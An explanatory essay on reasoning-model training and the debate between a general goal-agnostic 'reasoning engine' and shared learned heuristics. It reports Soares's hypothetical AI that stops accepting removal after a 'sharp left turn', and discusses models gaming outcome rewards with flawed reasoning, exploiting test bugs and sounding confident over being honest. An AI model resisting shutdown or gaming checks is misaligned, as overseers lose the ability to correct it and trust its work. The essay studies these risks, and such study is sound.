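# General reasoning engine or shared heuristics: which observations of reasoning models tell them apart

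## Reasoning models and the dispute over what their training produces

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers make one by further training a model that can already continue text, largely on math and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. This training often improves performance on other tasks too, such as science questions, planning puzzles and sometimes ordinary conversation. Researchers call a change in performance on tasks that weren't in the training *transfer*, and they disagree about what it shows. Some think the training builds a general procedure for working out how to reach any goal. Others think it strengthens many specific habits that happen to be useful in several subjects.

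### How developers make a reasoning model

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which developers run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) a little better. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports using 33 trillion tokens for the larger of two models. Much of the text used in pretraining is mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier reasoning model from the same company, points out that pretraining had therefore exposed the model to many written-out solutions before reinforcement learning began, so later training had plausible attempts to pick from.

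*Supervised fine-tuning* comes next in most recipes. Developers collect worked examples and train the model to imitate them token by token. If the problem is to write 16/64 in lowest terms, a worked example might divide top and bottom by 16 to get 1/4, and fine-tuning makes those words more probable. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) document an open recipe from Amazon that used about nine million examples, covering chat, science, mathematics, code and the use of software tools. They credit this stage with much of the finished model's breadth, and with teaching the model to lay out answers in a form that a checking program can read.

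In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own attempts without a worked example. A program or another model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. In mathematics the score is usually a *verifiable reward*, which comes from automatically checking the answer against a known result. For code, the check is whether it passes a test. In the first reinforcement stage of Rufus-Air, 83.5 per cent of the problems asked for the answer in a marked box, and a program compared the contents with a label about five tokens long, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

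Guo and colleagues used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, which samples 16 attempts at each question and grades each one against the rest of its group. An attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that a model makes four attempts at 16/64:

| Attempt | Working | Boxed answer | Reward | Advantage |
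|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Divides top and bottom by 16 | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| B | Strikes out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64 | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| C | Divides top and bottom by 16, but takes 64 ÷ 16 to be 3 | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |
| D | Divides correctly, then writes "a quarter" outside the box | none | 0 | −1 |

The update reinforces A and B equally, making both more probable, even though B's reasoning is nonsense. It makes C and D less probable, even though both used the right method. Guo and colleagues added a second reward, of equal weight, for placing the reasoning between the proper markers, but neither reward depends on whether the reasoning is sound.

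Attempts like B are common in practice. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic limit of rewarding final answers, which is that a model can reach a correct answer through flawed logic or lucky errors. For *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human graders checked solutions to olympiad-style problems by models trained with such rewards, and found 80.1 per cent of the final answers correct but only 39.7 per cent of the reasoning. The gap may well be narrower on easier problems. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the written reasoning affects the answer, by cutting it short at successive points and measuring how far the probability of the model's final answer moved. On 19 of 40 puzzle tasks, the written reasoning affected the answer less after reinforcement learning than before,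 though the model was small, with three billion parameters. As for D, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls answer matching simple but brittle, since a correct solution in an unexpected format can miss the reward.

Training would soon eliminate the trick of simplifying fractions by striking out shared digits. The trick turns 12/24 into 1/4, and over thousands of fractions it would lose more reward than it gained. Training favours whatever earns reward across the whole set of problems, but more than one kind of mechanism could do that, and the dispute is over which kind training produces.

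Many tasks are *open-ended tasks*, with no single answer for a program to check against. Explaining to a ten-year-old why 16/64 equals 1/4 is one example. For these tasks, developers use a *reward model*, a second model that learns from human preferences (or from another model's judgements standing in for them) to score whole answers. Guo and colleagues trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers and one for safety on 106,000 prompts with labelled responses. Long training against a reward model tends to produce answers that score well without being good. Guo and colleagues therefore used preference rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in their final stage, and Chang and colleagues put theirs at the end of an eight-stage sequence. In its newer recipe, DeepSeek trains separate experts for mathematics, code and other domains, each by fine-tuning and then reinforcement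 learning, and afterwards trains a single model to reproduce what the experts do.

A commercial model made in this way has practised nearly everything that anyone would think of testing, so its scores are poor evidence about transfer. To study transfer, researchers take a *base model*, meaning the model before the training stage under study, and train it on one subject alone. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They trained it only on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rose from 29.7 to 40.6 per cent.

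### Two accounts of the result

The *reasoning engine* hypothesis attributes such a gain to a single general procedure that can take in a very wide range of problems and goals and work out how to solve or achieve them. The procedure splits a task into parts, identifies which constraints bind, solves the parts and checks the result. Training on mathematics improves the procedure because mathematics uses it heavily. The same procedure would then help with debugging a program, planning a kitchen refit or planning a fraud, provided the model knows the relevant facts. On this view, the engine receives its objective as a separate input and is *goal-agnostic*, meaning that it can serve one objective as well as another.

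According to the *shared heuristics* hypothesis, training strengthens many learned habits rather than one central procedure. These habits include trying a small case first, substituting the answer back into the question, and listing the constraints before starting, and a model uses each one only on tasks that resemble those that earned reward. On this view, code improves after training on mathematics because programmers also try small cases and check results. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this idea, in which a problem first calls up a strategy from a shared library and the strategy then guides the answer. In this model, training on one subject changes how readily each strategy comes up in other subjects, which can improve or worsen the answers there. The habits may also include aims, as in shard theory, an older idea about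 people. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's proposal that human values are influences on decisions that past rewards formed and particular contexts activate. A model's habit of working until exactly one answer remains could likewise be both a skill and a preference for single answers.

Which account is right matters for safety because it affects whether a model's values carry over to unfamiliar domains. Suppose a company trains a model to be good at mathematics and honest with customers. If skill is separate from aims, the skill can spread to a new domain because the reasoning engine works there too, but the honesty might not. The company could then have a model that is highly capable at tasks where nobody has checked its aims. Nate Soares, an AI-safety researcher, argued for a similar reason in a 2022 essay that capabilities will generalise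 further than alignment. If skill instead consists of habits with aims built into them, a domain that triggers the skill should tend to trigger the aims too. This is only partly reassuring, because the aims that carry over are the ones that training happened to reward, and these could easily include "produce something that passes the check".

### How widely the machinery applies, and where its goal comes from

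The dispute conflates two questions that have separate answers. The first is how wide a range of tasks the learned machinery works on. The second is whether the machinery receives its goal as a separate input or has the goal built in. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) draws a related distinction between two ways a trained system can fail in new circumstances. It may act incompetently, or it may competently pursue the wrong goal. A better model of the world helps with incompetence, but it can make the second failure worse, because the system then plans more effectively towards the wrong goal.

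Each answer about breadth can go with each answer about goals:

- Wide machinery with the goal as an input. A mathematical optimisation solver, the sort of program that schedules airline crews and plans how to cut sheet metal, accepts any objective that its user can write as a formula, over a vast range of problems.
- Narrow machinery with the goal as an input. A car's route planner is useless for anything except roads. Within that domain it will take the driver to any address, and it will minimise time, distance or tolls on request.
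- Narrow machinery with the goal built in. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a game-playing agent that learned to fetch a coin which always sat in the same place. With the coin somewhere else, the agent could still move about competently, but it went to the wrong position.
- Wide machinery with the goal built in. Imagine a model that reasons well about law, medicine and cooking, and steers every discussion towards one short, checkable answer, even for a user who asked for a range of possibilities.

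The reasoning engine is broad and takes its goal as an input. Shared heuristics, in the strong form of the view, cover a patchwork of domains and have aims built in. A language model could also be narrow but serve any goal within its domain, like the route planner, or be broad but unable to set its goal aside, like the imaginary adviser. This makes it hard to infer from a model's breadth whether its goal is built in.

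Outside language models, some reinforcement learning researchers deliberately separate the goal from the machinery that pursues it. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) surveys methods that learn how the world works before they have any reward to pursue. One of them, *successor features*, writes the value of an action as ψ · w, where ψ lists how much of each feature the action is expected to produce over time and w lists how much the current goal weights each feature. To change the goal, one replaces w and keeps ψ. The old learning is guaranteed to help with a new goal only if the same features can express that goal. A route planner that stores only times, distances and tolls, for example, cannot find the most scenic road. Whether a system takes its goal as an input is therefore a matter of degree, which depends on how wide a range of goals it accepts.

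Nobody builds such a separation into a reasoning model. Any chat model accepts instructions, so in a trivial sense its goal is always an input, but that leaves open whether a skill trained under one objective will work for another. A useful measure of this is *redirectability*, or how much of a trained skill remains when the model receives a different objective. Experiments on transfer seldom measure it. Huan and colleagues tested their models on twelve benchmarks, from olympiad mathematics to questions about conversations, but scored every benchmark by accuracy, so the objective of giving a correct response hardly varied. Their results are evidence about how broadly skills transfer across tasks, but say little about whether those skills can serve a different goal.

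### When an observation tells the two views apart

A result can fit one hypothesis very well and still be almost no evidence for it, because it fits the rival nearly as well. What counts is the *likelihood ratio*: the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Bayes' rule then gives the effect on anyone's opinion:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

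People who believe in a general reasoning engine expect training on mathematics to improve coding, because a general procedure should help with programming. Those who believe in shared heuristics expect this almost as strongly, because code and mathematics both reward exact, stepwise work with a check at the end. The table illustrates this for a reader who starts at even odds, and adds an observation on which the two sides disagree more sharply. All its figures are invented.

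| Observation | Probability given an engine | Probability given shared heuristics | Likelihood ratio | Belief in an engine if it occurs | Belief in an engine if it fails to occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on mathematics improves code | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% | 33% |
| Most of a trained skill survives a new objective | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 78% | 27% |

The gain in code moves the reader from 50 to 53 per cent (0.9 divided by 0.9 + 0.8), while the observation about a new objective moves the same reader to 78 per cent. It would take eleven independent results as weak as the code gain to match the observation about a new objective. The last column shows that a *failure* of mathematics to help with code would have been far more informative than the success, because both views made success likely.

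The probabilities in this dispute come from judgement. Someone who describes shared heuristics loosely enough can give almost any result a probability of 0.8, and then nothing counts against the view. Defenders of a general reasoning engine can do the same by blaming every failure on missing knowledge. The arithmetic is only useful if each side commits to a definite version of its hypothesis and states how likely a result is under that version before seeing the result.

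Likelihood ratios from repeated results can be multiplied only if the results are independent given each hypothesis, and experiments on reasoning models often share a base model, a set of problems, or both. Ten independent gains in code, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would raise belief in a general reasoning engine from 50 to 76 per cent. But if two teams train the same base model on the same problems, the second team's gain is close to certain on either view once the first team has found one. If the probability of that second gain is, say, 0.97 on the engine view and 0.95 on the heuristics view, it raises belief in an engine only from 52.9 to 53.5 per cent, whereas an independent gain would raise it to 55.9.

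The published work already has this problem. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the mathematics problems that Huan and colleagues had used with the same model. Their experiment is a valuable check on the original finding, but it is far from a second independent observation of how reasoning models behave. They also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model, on the same problems, and its scores on many tasks outside mathematics moved in the opposite direction from Qwen's. The comparison is imperfect because the Gemma model had already been trained to follow instructions, while the Qwen model had only been pretrained. Even so, a good part of what looks like an effect of reinforcement learning seems to depend on the starting model. Five papers on one Qwen model should count as more than one result but well under five. After the first, a single replication on an unrelated base model may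 provide more evidence than the other four Qwen papers together.

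## The case for a general reasoning engine that can serve any goal

The best-known defenders of a general reasoning engine set out the idea in 2022, before reasoning models existed, in essays and comment threads on forums for AI-safety researchers. They were thinking about advanced AI in general, and argued from how training works and how people plan. They didn't fit the theory to the results on transfer, which came later. But some of their premises, and some of their critics', describe an older kind of language model.

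### Soares's argument

Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* starts from the claim that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. One lesson is to avoid convincing yourself that bad outcomes are unlikely. A system that makes this mistake will lose at strategy games and design bridges that fall down, so training on either task should discourage it.

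He next argues that these lessons share a simple structure, and he compares them to arithmetic. When four people empty their bags of apples onto a table and two people share out the pile, the same few rules apply as for money or bricks, so someone who knows the rules doesn't need a separate theory of apples.

Soares concludes that training tends to produce the same general skill from many starting points, as rain falling anywhere on a hillside ends up in the valley. He calls this an "attractor well". His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection had no foresight and never rewarded rocket engineering, yet it produced brains that people used to get to the moon.

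The last step in the argument is that the skill has a "free parameter", the goal the system optimises for, and nothing comparable pulls that goal towards what the developers want. Similarly, natural selection favoured human ancestors for passing on their genes. Their descendants can now reason explicitly about how to do this, but they have used that ability to invent condoms, which prevent it.

To show the danger, Soares imagines a lab that trains its AI in many video games. The lab trains the system to avoid wishful thinking, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to give good answers to moral questions, and this seems to work. Then the system becomes competent at science far outside its training, which Soares calls a "sharp left turn". The training against wishful thinking still holds, because accurate beliefs help with any goal. But the system no longer accepts removal, because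 it can achieve very little once it is switched off.

If the goal is a free parameter, as Soares argues, then training could have produced an equally capable system with a different goal. It doesn't follow that a finished system would work equally well for a new goal it was given. His example of general intelligence is people, and he expects them to fight anyone who tries to take away their enjoyment of food. If the argument is sound, it supports the idea of machinery that works on a very wide range of tasks, but the goal could still be built in.

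### General-purpose search

The argument still needs a reason why the machinery would accept new goals. The AI-safety researcher John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2022), offers one in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. A colleague of his had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, settle neighbours' complaints about a party and ship books abroad by Christmas. The colleague did most of these jobs only once, but did them decently. Wentworth infers that people have some general ability to plan, and he calls the planning part *general-purpose search*. This process takes a problem or goal from a fairly wide class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It needn't solve every possible problem, and it doesn't include gathering information or carrying out the plan.

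Wentworth's shopping trip shows a search that starts with the tightest constraint. This takes less work than listing complete plans and throwing out the bad ones, which is what many readers had assumed "search" meant. A shopper with a dozen grocery stores in reach and a crowded calendar thinks about time first, because time rules out most plans. Having found a free slot, the shopper picks a store near wherever they'll be. Then they remember that frozen food has to go straight home, which favours a slot at the end of the day. They can leave planning the route until later.

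Taking the constraints in turn requires fewer checks because the numbers of options are added instead of multiplied. In an invented example with 60 half-hour slots, 12 stores and 5 routes to each store, there are 3,600 complete plans. A shopper who goes through the 60 slots, checks which of the 4 free ones come just before going home, picks one, and then compares the 12 stores and the 5 routes to the chosen store makes 60 + 4 + 12 + 5 = 81 checks.

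Looking at the calendar first is a heuristic, so Wentworth needs to explain how a planner that relies on heuristics can be general. He argues that there are general methods for making heuristics. In the best understood method, *problem relaxation*, the planner ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses that solution as a guide to the full problem. In a maze, for example, the shortest path would be a straight line if there were no walls, so the planner can prioritize places with a shorter straight-line distance to the exit.

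A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, uses relaxation this way. It ranks each place by the distance travelled so far plus an estimate of the distance left. For a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, Sacramento scores roughly 620 km by road plus 1,000 km in a straight line, or 1,620 km. Phoenix scores about 600 plus 1,800, or 2,400 km, so the algorithm explores Sacramento first. It doesn't have to list every route to Seattle. The estimate can't make A* miss the shortest route, because no road is shorter than a straight line.

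The argument about goals comes from the way such a planner splits up its work. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it may first ask how to get from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is a new problem with a new goal. A planner that calls on itself for each part must accept whatever goal the part requires. One reusable procedure that takes the goal as an input is also a more compact way to do this than a separate procedure for each goal. (Wentworth has proposed using this property to make AI safe, by changing the target of the search.)

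The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that models trained on checkable puzzles learn to break problems into intermediate calculations, along with a number of strategies for going back and forth. Breaking problems up fits Wentworth's picture, but a believer in shared heuristics would also say that the models learn "a number of strategies". In a comment under Wentworth's post, Nathan Helm-Burger suggests a sharper test of whether a system can generate new heuristics for a new kind of problem or only reuses the few it has already discovered.

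### Heuristics that are local but serve many goals

Wentworth also remarks that heuristics tend to depend on the environment much more than on the goal. Looking for a free slot first helps a busy person plan a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema, but it would be much less useful to someone with empty days. He attributes this to the environment imposing the same constraints, such as limited time and money, on nearly everything people do in it.

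This allows a position between the two hypotheses. A model could consist mostly of learned habits, each confined to one domain but useful for almost any goal within it. For example, trying small cases helps a mathematician equally whether the aim is to prove a conjecture or refute it, but it might not help someone plan a wedding. Such a model would resemble the car's route planner. Its gains would fade as tasks became less like mathematics, as shared heuristics predict, but within mathematics they would survive a change of objective, as the engine view predicts. Narrow transfer would therefore be evidence against a broad engine, but little evidence that the skill was tied to particular aims.

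The remark has exceptions. A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth's companion post from 2022, brings up Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with very specialised rules for judging whether a position is likely to win. If its goal became having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, the board and the legal moves would stay the same, but its rules for recognising a winning position and its stored table of endgames would be useless. The goal-agnostic pattern seems to hold best for heuristics that come from the constraints of a domain, and worst for those that training has tuned to one measure of success. Reinforcement learning on final answers could produce either kind.

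### Whether training favours compact programs

Training might not find a general engine even if one is possible, but Wentworth argues that it probably will. The argument comes from an earlier paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*. If a way of solving problems fixes only a few of a network's parameters, the rest can vary freely, so more settings of the network implement it and training is more likely to find one of them. Suppose a toy network has ten on-off switches as its parameters. A general rule that fixes three switches leaves 2⁷ = 128 working settings, while a collection of separate tricks that fixes eight leaves 2² = 4. A random setting is therefore 32 times as likely to implement the general rule. Wentworth expects this bias towards compact solutions to favour a few general pieces over many specialised ones, provided that training includes a wide variety of problems.

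Ivan Vendrov disputes this in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). Human programmers like short programs because their own time is limited, but a short program can be very slow. Bogosort, perhaps the shortest sorting program, shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. Training a network instead looks for the parameters that do best within fixed limits on computation and memory, which Vendrov illustrates with 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. He argues that search uses computation the network could have used to find a better direct answer, so the result "might well be a diffuse bundle of heuristics". He makes an exception for domains with few shortcuts, such as randomly generated mazes, where search requires little extra computation.

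Vendrov also doubts that the human precedent applies to neural networks. Brain designs had to be encoded in a small genome, which favours compact ones, whereas networks have parameters to spare. He credits human success mainly to knowledge accumulated through culture, and much less to individual skill at search. Soares mentions the objection from culture but declines to argue about it. His own evidence is that humans broke sharply from the trend in measures such as airspeed and cargo capacity. But aeroplanes appeared only about a century ago, and human brains had changed little for tens of thousands of years before that, which fits Vendrov's explanation better.

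Part of the disagreement was over the word "search". Vendrov used it to mean evaluating many candidates before choosing one, while Wentworth meant general problem solving by any method. After Wentworth pointed to relaxation and to planners that call themselves, Vendrov wrote that he was substantially more inclined to expect something like A* inside trained systems. He still thought the compactness argument was wrong for the networks of the time. He also noted that the point about planners calling themselves applies only to networks that feed their results back into themselves, which the usual language models of 2022 did not do.

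Reasoning models in effect feed their results back. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering runs its network 10,000 times, and each run can use the output of earlier ones. The model can set itself a subproblem, solve it and return to the main question, so it is no longer limited to 50 sequential steps. That makes an engine more feasible, though it doesn't show that training builds one. Yu and colleagues found that written reasoning often has less influence on the answer after reinforcement learning, which is a reason for caution about how much the extra steps contribute.

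The claim about compactness has gained some support since 2022. The Oxford physicist Ard Louis and three students measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. They found that networks have a built-in bias toward simple functions, strong enough to offset the far greater number of complex ones. Vendrov had objected that if short descriptions dominated, developers could shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice they had managed about 2. Lucius Bushnaq, another researcher in the thread under Wentworth's post, replied that the redundancy may be spread across combinations of parameters, leaving no individual parameters to delete. In *From SLT to AIT* (2025), Bushnaq later derived an upper limit on the prediction errors of an idealised Bayesian learner that uses neural networks, and the limit also covers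 data unlike the training data.

*Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a discussion between Bushnaq and the researcher Kaarel, gives a good example of a short rule that networks struggle to learn. Someone secretly chooses some positions in a string of bits and labels the string 1 if an odd number of the chosen bits are 1. Simple linear algebra will recover the chosen positions from examples. Bushnaq answered that people can find some things that network training can't, and that this doesn't count against his claim. He may be right, but the example does count against quickly inferring that training will find a rule because it is short. An engine would also need a path on which each small change in the parameters improves the score. And a preference for simple functions concerns what a network computes, so a modest set of habits could satisfy it as well as a planner could.

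### Unfamiliar problems and the training loss

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Thane Ruthenis added an argument that Wentworth agreed he had missed. Agents keep facing situations they have never met before, so they can't have memorised a response. If failure is fatal, this puts direct pressure on them to become general. Developers create a milder form of this pressure when they avoid repeating training examples, and a stronger one when they put a system into entirely new environments.

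The argument for a general reasoning engine is much stronger for a model trained on hundreds of unlike environments than for one trained on mathematics alone. A model that trains on 100,000 different competition problems can't pass by memorising answers, but they are all still competition problems, so a habit that works on every one of them earns full reward even if it would fail completely at planning a wedding.

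Another argument is that good reasoning lowers the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, on almost any task, even a badly designed one. A model that learns to exploit a bug in a company's programming tests must still work out how the tests function, which is a useful skill. But if the company rewards honesty using raters who can't tell an honest answer from a confident one, the model learns to sound confident and may become less honest. Mistakes in reasoning also tend to come to light later. A wrong belief about a piece of software is exposed when the model's program crashes, but overstated confidence causes no such visible failure.

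Preference data also gives feedback on values, and developers can collect more of it. A capable model may need fairly little, since it already knows a great deal about what people want. But preference ratings reward whatever the raters like, so the argument still holds wherever raters make systematic mistakes. It is a better argument about values than about whether the model has a general reasoning engine. Checking one's work is a habit that also lowers the loss on nearly everything, so a model with many widely useful habits and no central planner would improve on many tasks too.

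### Shah's doubt

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, made the most direct challenge to the idea of a general reasoning engine in a comment on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Shah thought that the AI systems people will care about probably won't contain a search that anyone could redirect. He considered such a search unlikely from the start, because its existence is a very specific claim about how intelligence works and he found the arguments for it fairly weak. He also thought that search takes too much computation. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might consider ten, or even a million, but then most of the skill lies in whatever generated those plans, which may be specific to the old goal.

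Wentworth replied by pointing to relaxation and to heuristics that depend on the environment. Shah then separated two designs. In one, the whole system searches for ways to achieve a single goal, and he saw no reason why training wouldn't fill it with shortcuts specific to that goal. In the other, search is a component that the rest of the system calls with different problems. Wentworth meant the second and repeated that a planner must be able to call itself on subproblems. Shah conceded that this design was plausible and that his argument about efficiency didn't clearly apply to it. He still expected training to fit real systems much more closely to their own domains, with search playing only a minor part.

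Wentworth believes that people, his best example of a general engine, have a redirectable search, but he also conceded that most people spend most of their time running on stored answers. By the end of the exchange, the two disagreed more about how much such a search contributes than about whether it exists. A reasoning model might well contain a general planner that accounts for a tenth of its gains, or nine-tenths, and its improvement at coding after training on mathematics would look much the same either way.

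### What would change Soares's mind

Soares anticipated the complaint that nothing could count against his view. He said in advance that a language model answering moral questions as well as it answers other questions would be little evidence either way, because knowing the right answer is different from caring about it. He would reconsider if researchers reached a technical understanding of intelligence that undermined his account. He could also imagine changing his mind if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he said only that he hoped to recognise them when he saw them. A full superintelligence that made no such turn would convince him, but too late to be useful. He admits that most of the advance evidence he expects is evidence people already have, and calls this inconvenient.

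He named no thresholds, so the forecast is hard to score. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted curves to four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, which it attributes to reasoning models. Faster progress is roughly what one would expect if training had started to build something general, but it would also follow if a productive new stage of training had strengthened many habits at once. Soares's sharp left turn also requires good behaviour to break down.

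A review posted under Soares's essay describes how a network might begin as a loose collection of heuristics and become a coherent agent later in training, either gradually or suddenly, with goals that differ from those the heuristics had served. If so, current models should contain heuristics if they have not yet changed, and finding them is little evidence about larger models. Researchers can use existing models to test only a stronger form of the engine hypothesis, which holds that the reinforcement learning developers already do has built the engine.

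## The case for heuristics shared between domains

The case for shared heuristics starts with the fact that reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that produced a rewarded attempt, most strongly in similar situations. A model that earns reward by substituting its answer back into an equation becomes more likely to do so on similar problems. The update doesn't have to build a central procedure that would also check answers about a train timetable.

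### Habits that carry aims

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope built their shard theory of human values on this idea. The forum overview *Shard Theory* lists their founding essay under 4 September 2022. CHAI illustrates the theory with someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward in the brain, which reinforces the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and makes them more likely in similar situations. Eventually the person develops a "friendship shard", a lasting influence on decisions that is active around friends.

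Turner applied the same reasoning to machines. His example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts trash in a can. Just before the reward, the robot's network is recognising trash and reaching for it, so the update strengthens those computations. The network wasn't computing anything about the button, so the update doesn't make the robot tend to pursue button presses. The same computations make the robot both good at collecting trash and inclined to collect it. A habit can therefore include an aim, which leaves no obvious place for the free parameter in Soares's argument.

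In Turner and Pope's account of shard theory, shards act by influencing a planner that they all share. For example, seeing a familiar bottle activates a baby's juice shard, which brings juice to the planner's attention because doing so has led to juice before. Turner has also objected to equating the theory with a bundle of shallow rules, and he pictures heuristics that interlock and gradually add up to intelligence. Shard theory therefore conflicts with the engine hypothesis mainly over goals. Someone could accept all of shard theory and still think that a reasoning model has one planner that works on nearly any subject, with many learned aims competing to direct it.

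Turner's group studied a small network trained to find cheese in mazes and found some evidence that its aims depended on circumstances. They put the cheese somewhere new and, in about 5,000 mazes, examined the square where the route to the cheese split from the route to its usual place during training. A few features of each maze were enough to predict which way the network would go. This suggests that the network had learned two aims, reaching the cheese and reaching its usual place, and that the layout determined which one it followed. But the network is very different from a language model, so the result may not carry over.

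### What broad training does to narrow habits

The most important objection for reasoning models comes from Lawrence Chan, an AI-safety researcher who appraised shard theory in December 2022. He argues that narrow habits become less competitive as training covers more kinds of task. A robot rewarded only for collecting trash can manage with habits about trash. If it also has to write sonnets and fill in tax returns, its successes have almost nothing in common except the reward. A system that represents what earns reward and works out how to get it should then outscore one with a patchwork of habits, and it would look much more like a reasoning engine directed at a goal.

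Turner's partial answer was that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in a game is the only red object, training favours seeking red things just as much as reaching the goal. Chan agrees, but expects fewer such correlates as the tasks become more varied. Turner had similarly conceded that, on a broad curriculum, every task might reinforce thinking about reward, while each specialised habit is reinforced only by its own task.

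Turner conceded more in a 2025 note on language models. He accepted that in 2022 he had overlooked how pretraining could give a model thoughts about reward for reinforcement learning to strengthen. A pretrained language model has been trained on text about graders, exams and test suites, so its thoughts could involve them from the first step of reinforcement learning, whereas a robot that starts with a blank network has no such thoughts.

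The objection, like Ruthenis's argument from unfamiliar problems, is much weaker when applied to models trained only on mathematics, and most of the evidence on transfer comes from those models.

Chan also complained that shard theory didn't define a shard precisely or give a procedure for finding one in a network. Its defenders can therefore widen or narrow a habit's "context" to fit the results.

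### Picking a strategy and then carrying it out

The strategy-library model of Cheng and colleagues makes the idea exact enough to calculate with, though it has no place for aims. For a problem x, the model picks a strategy z from a fixed library and then writes an answer y:

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

Here π(z | x) is the probability of picking strategy z for problem x. It is proportional to exp(θ(z) · φ(x)), where φ(x) is a list of numbers describing the problem's features and θ(z) is a list of adjustable weights for the strategy. A strategy is therefore more likely when its weights match the features. Training changes the weights but not the features. Since every problem uses the same weights, an update made for one problem also affects the choice of strategy on others with similar features.

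The size of the effect on a new problem x′ depends on its overlap with each training problem xᵢ:

c(x′, xᵢ) = φ(x′) · φ(xᵢ) / ‖φ(xᵢ)‖²

The overlap is 1 if the two problems have identical features and 0 if their features have nothing in common, and it can be negative. Theorem 4.1 in the paper then gives the strategy probabilities on the new problem after any amount of training t, with π₀ standing for the base model:

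πₜ(z | x′) ∝ π₀(z | x′) × ∏ᵢ [πₜ(z | xᵢ) / π₀(z | xᵢ)]^c(x′, xᵢ)

The formula raises the factor by which training changed a strategy's probability on each training problem to the power of that problem's overlap with the new one, then multiplies the results together. On a logarithmic scale, each training problem therefore shifts the preference between two strategies in proportion to its overlap. For example, if there is one training problem, and training multiplied the odds of strategy A against strategy C on it by 16, then the odds on a new problem with an overlap of 0.5 are multiplied by 16^0.5, which is 4. The odds would stay the same if the overlap were zero and move towards C if it were negative.

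The second part of the theorem describes where training ends up. The training objective includes a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from the base model. As β shrinks towards zero, the trained model uses only the strategies with the most support from training, where support means the total overlap with the training problems on which the strategy works:

S(x′) = the strategies z with the largest value of Σᵢ c(x′, xᵢ) × [1 if z works on xᵢ, otherwise 0]

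Within that set, the model keeps the base model's proportions. If M(x′) is the set of strategies that work on the new problem, the chance of picking one of them is

π₀(S(x′) ∩ M(x′) | x′) / π₀(S(x′) | x′)

The theorem assumes that the training problems have no feature overlap, so φ(xᵢ) · φ(xⱼ) = 0 for any two of them, although Cheng and colleagues say that linear independence is enough. It also assumes that the answer stage is flexible enough to separate right answers from wrong ones on every training problem. This means that for each possible answer y there must be a direction u(y) such that, for every training problem xᵢ and every strategy z that works on it, φ(xᵢ, z) · u(y) = c − f, where c is 1 if y is correct for xᵢ and 0 if not, and f is the fraction of possible answers that are correct. Getting from choosing a strategy to solving the new problem requires a further assumption, that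 training on the old problems leaves the model exactly as good as before at carrying out each strategy on the new one.

### Three strategies and a new task

Suppose the base model would pick strategies A, B and C on a new task with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A and B both earned reward in training and have equal support, while C never worked. By the end of training, the model has dropped C and kept the original 5 to 3 ratio between A and B, so it picks A with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and B with probability 0.375. For simplicity, the table below counts a task as solved whenever the model picks a strategy that works. The middle column multiplies the odds of A against C and of B against C by four, as in the earlier example.

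| What works on the new task | Success before training | Partway through | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.625 |
| Only C | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Either A or C | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.625 |

The same training improves performance on the first task and ruins it on the second. In the last row, training hurts performance even though the strategy it favours most works perfectly well, because the model stops using another strategy that also worked and uses B in more of its attempts.

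The end point depends on A and B having exactly equal support. If A had even slightly more, the limit would give A all the probability, and performance on a task that needed B would fall to zero. No real training run reaches that limit, so the middle column is probably a better guide to what happens in practice.

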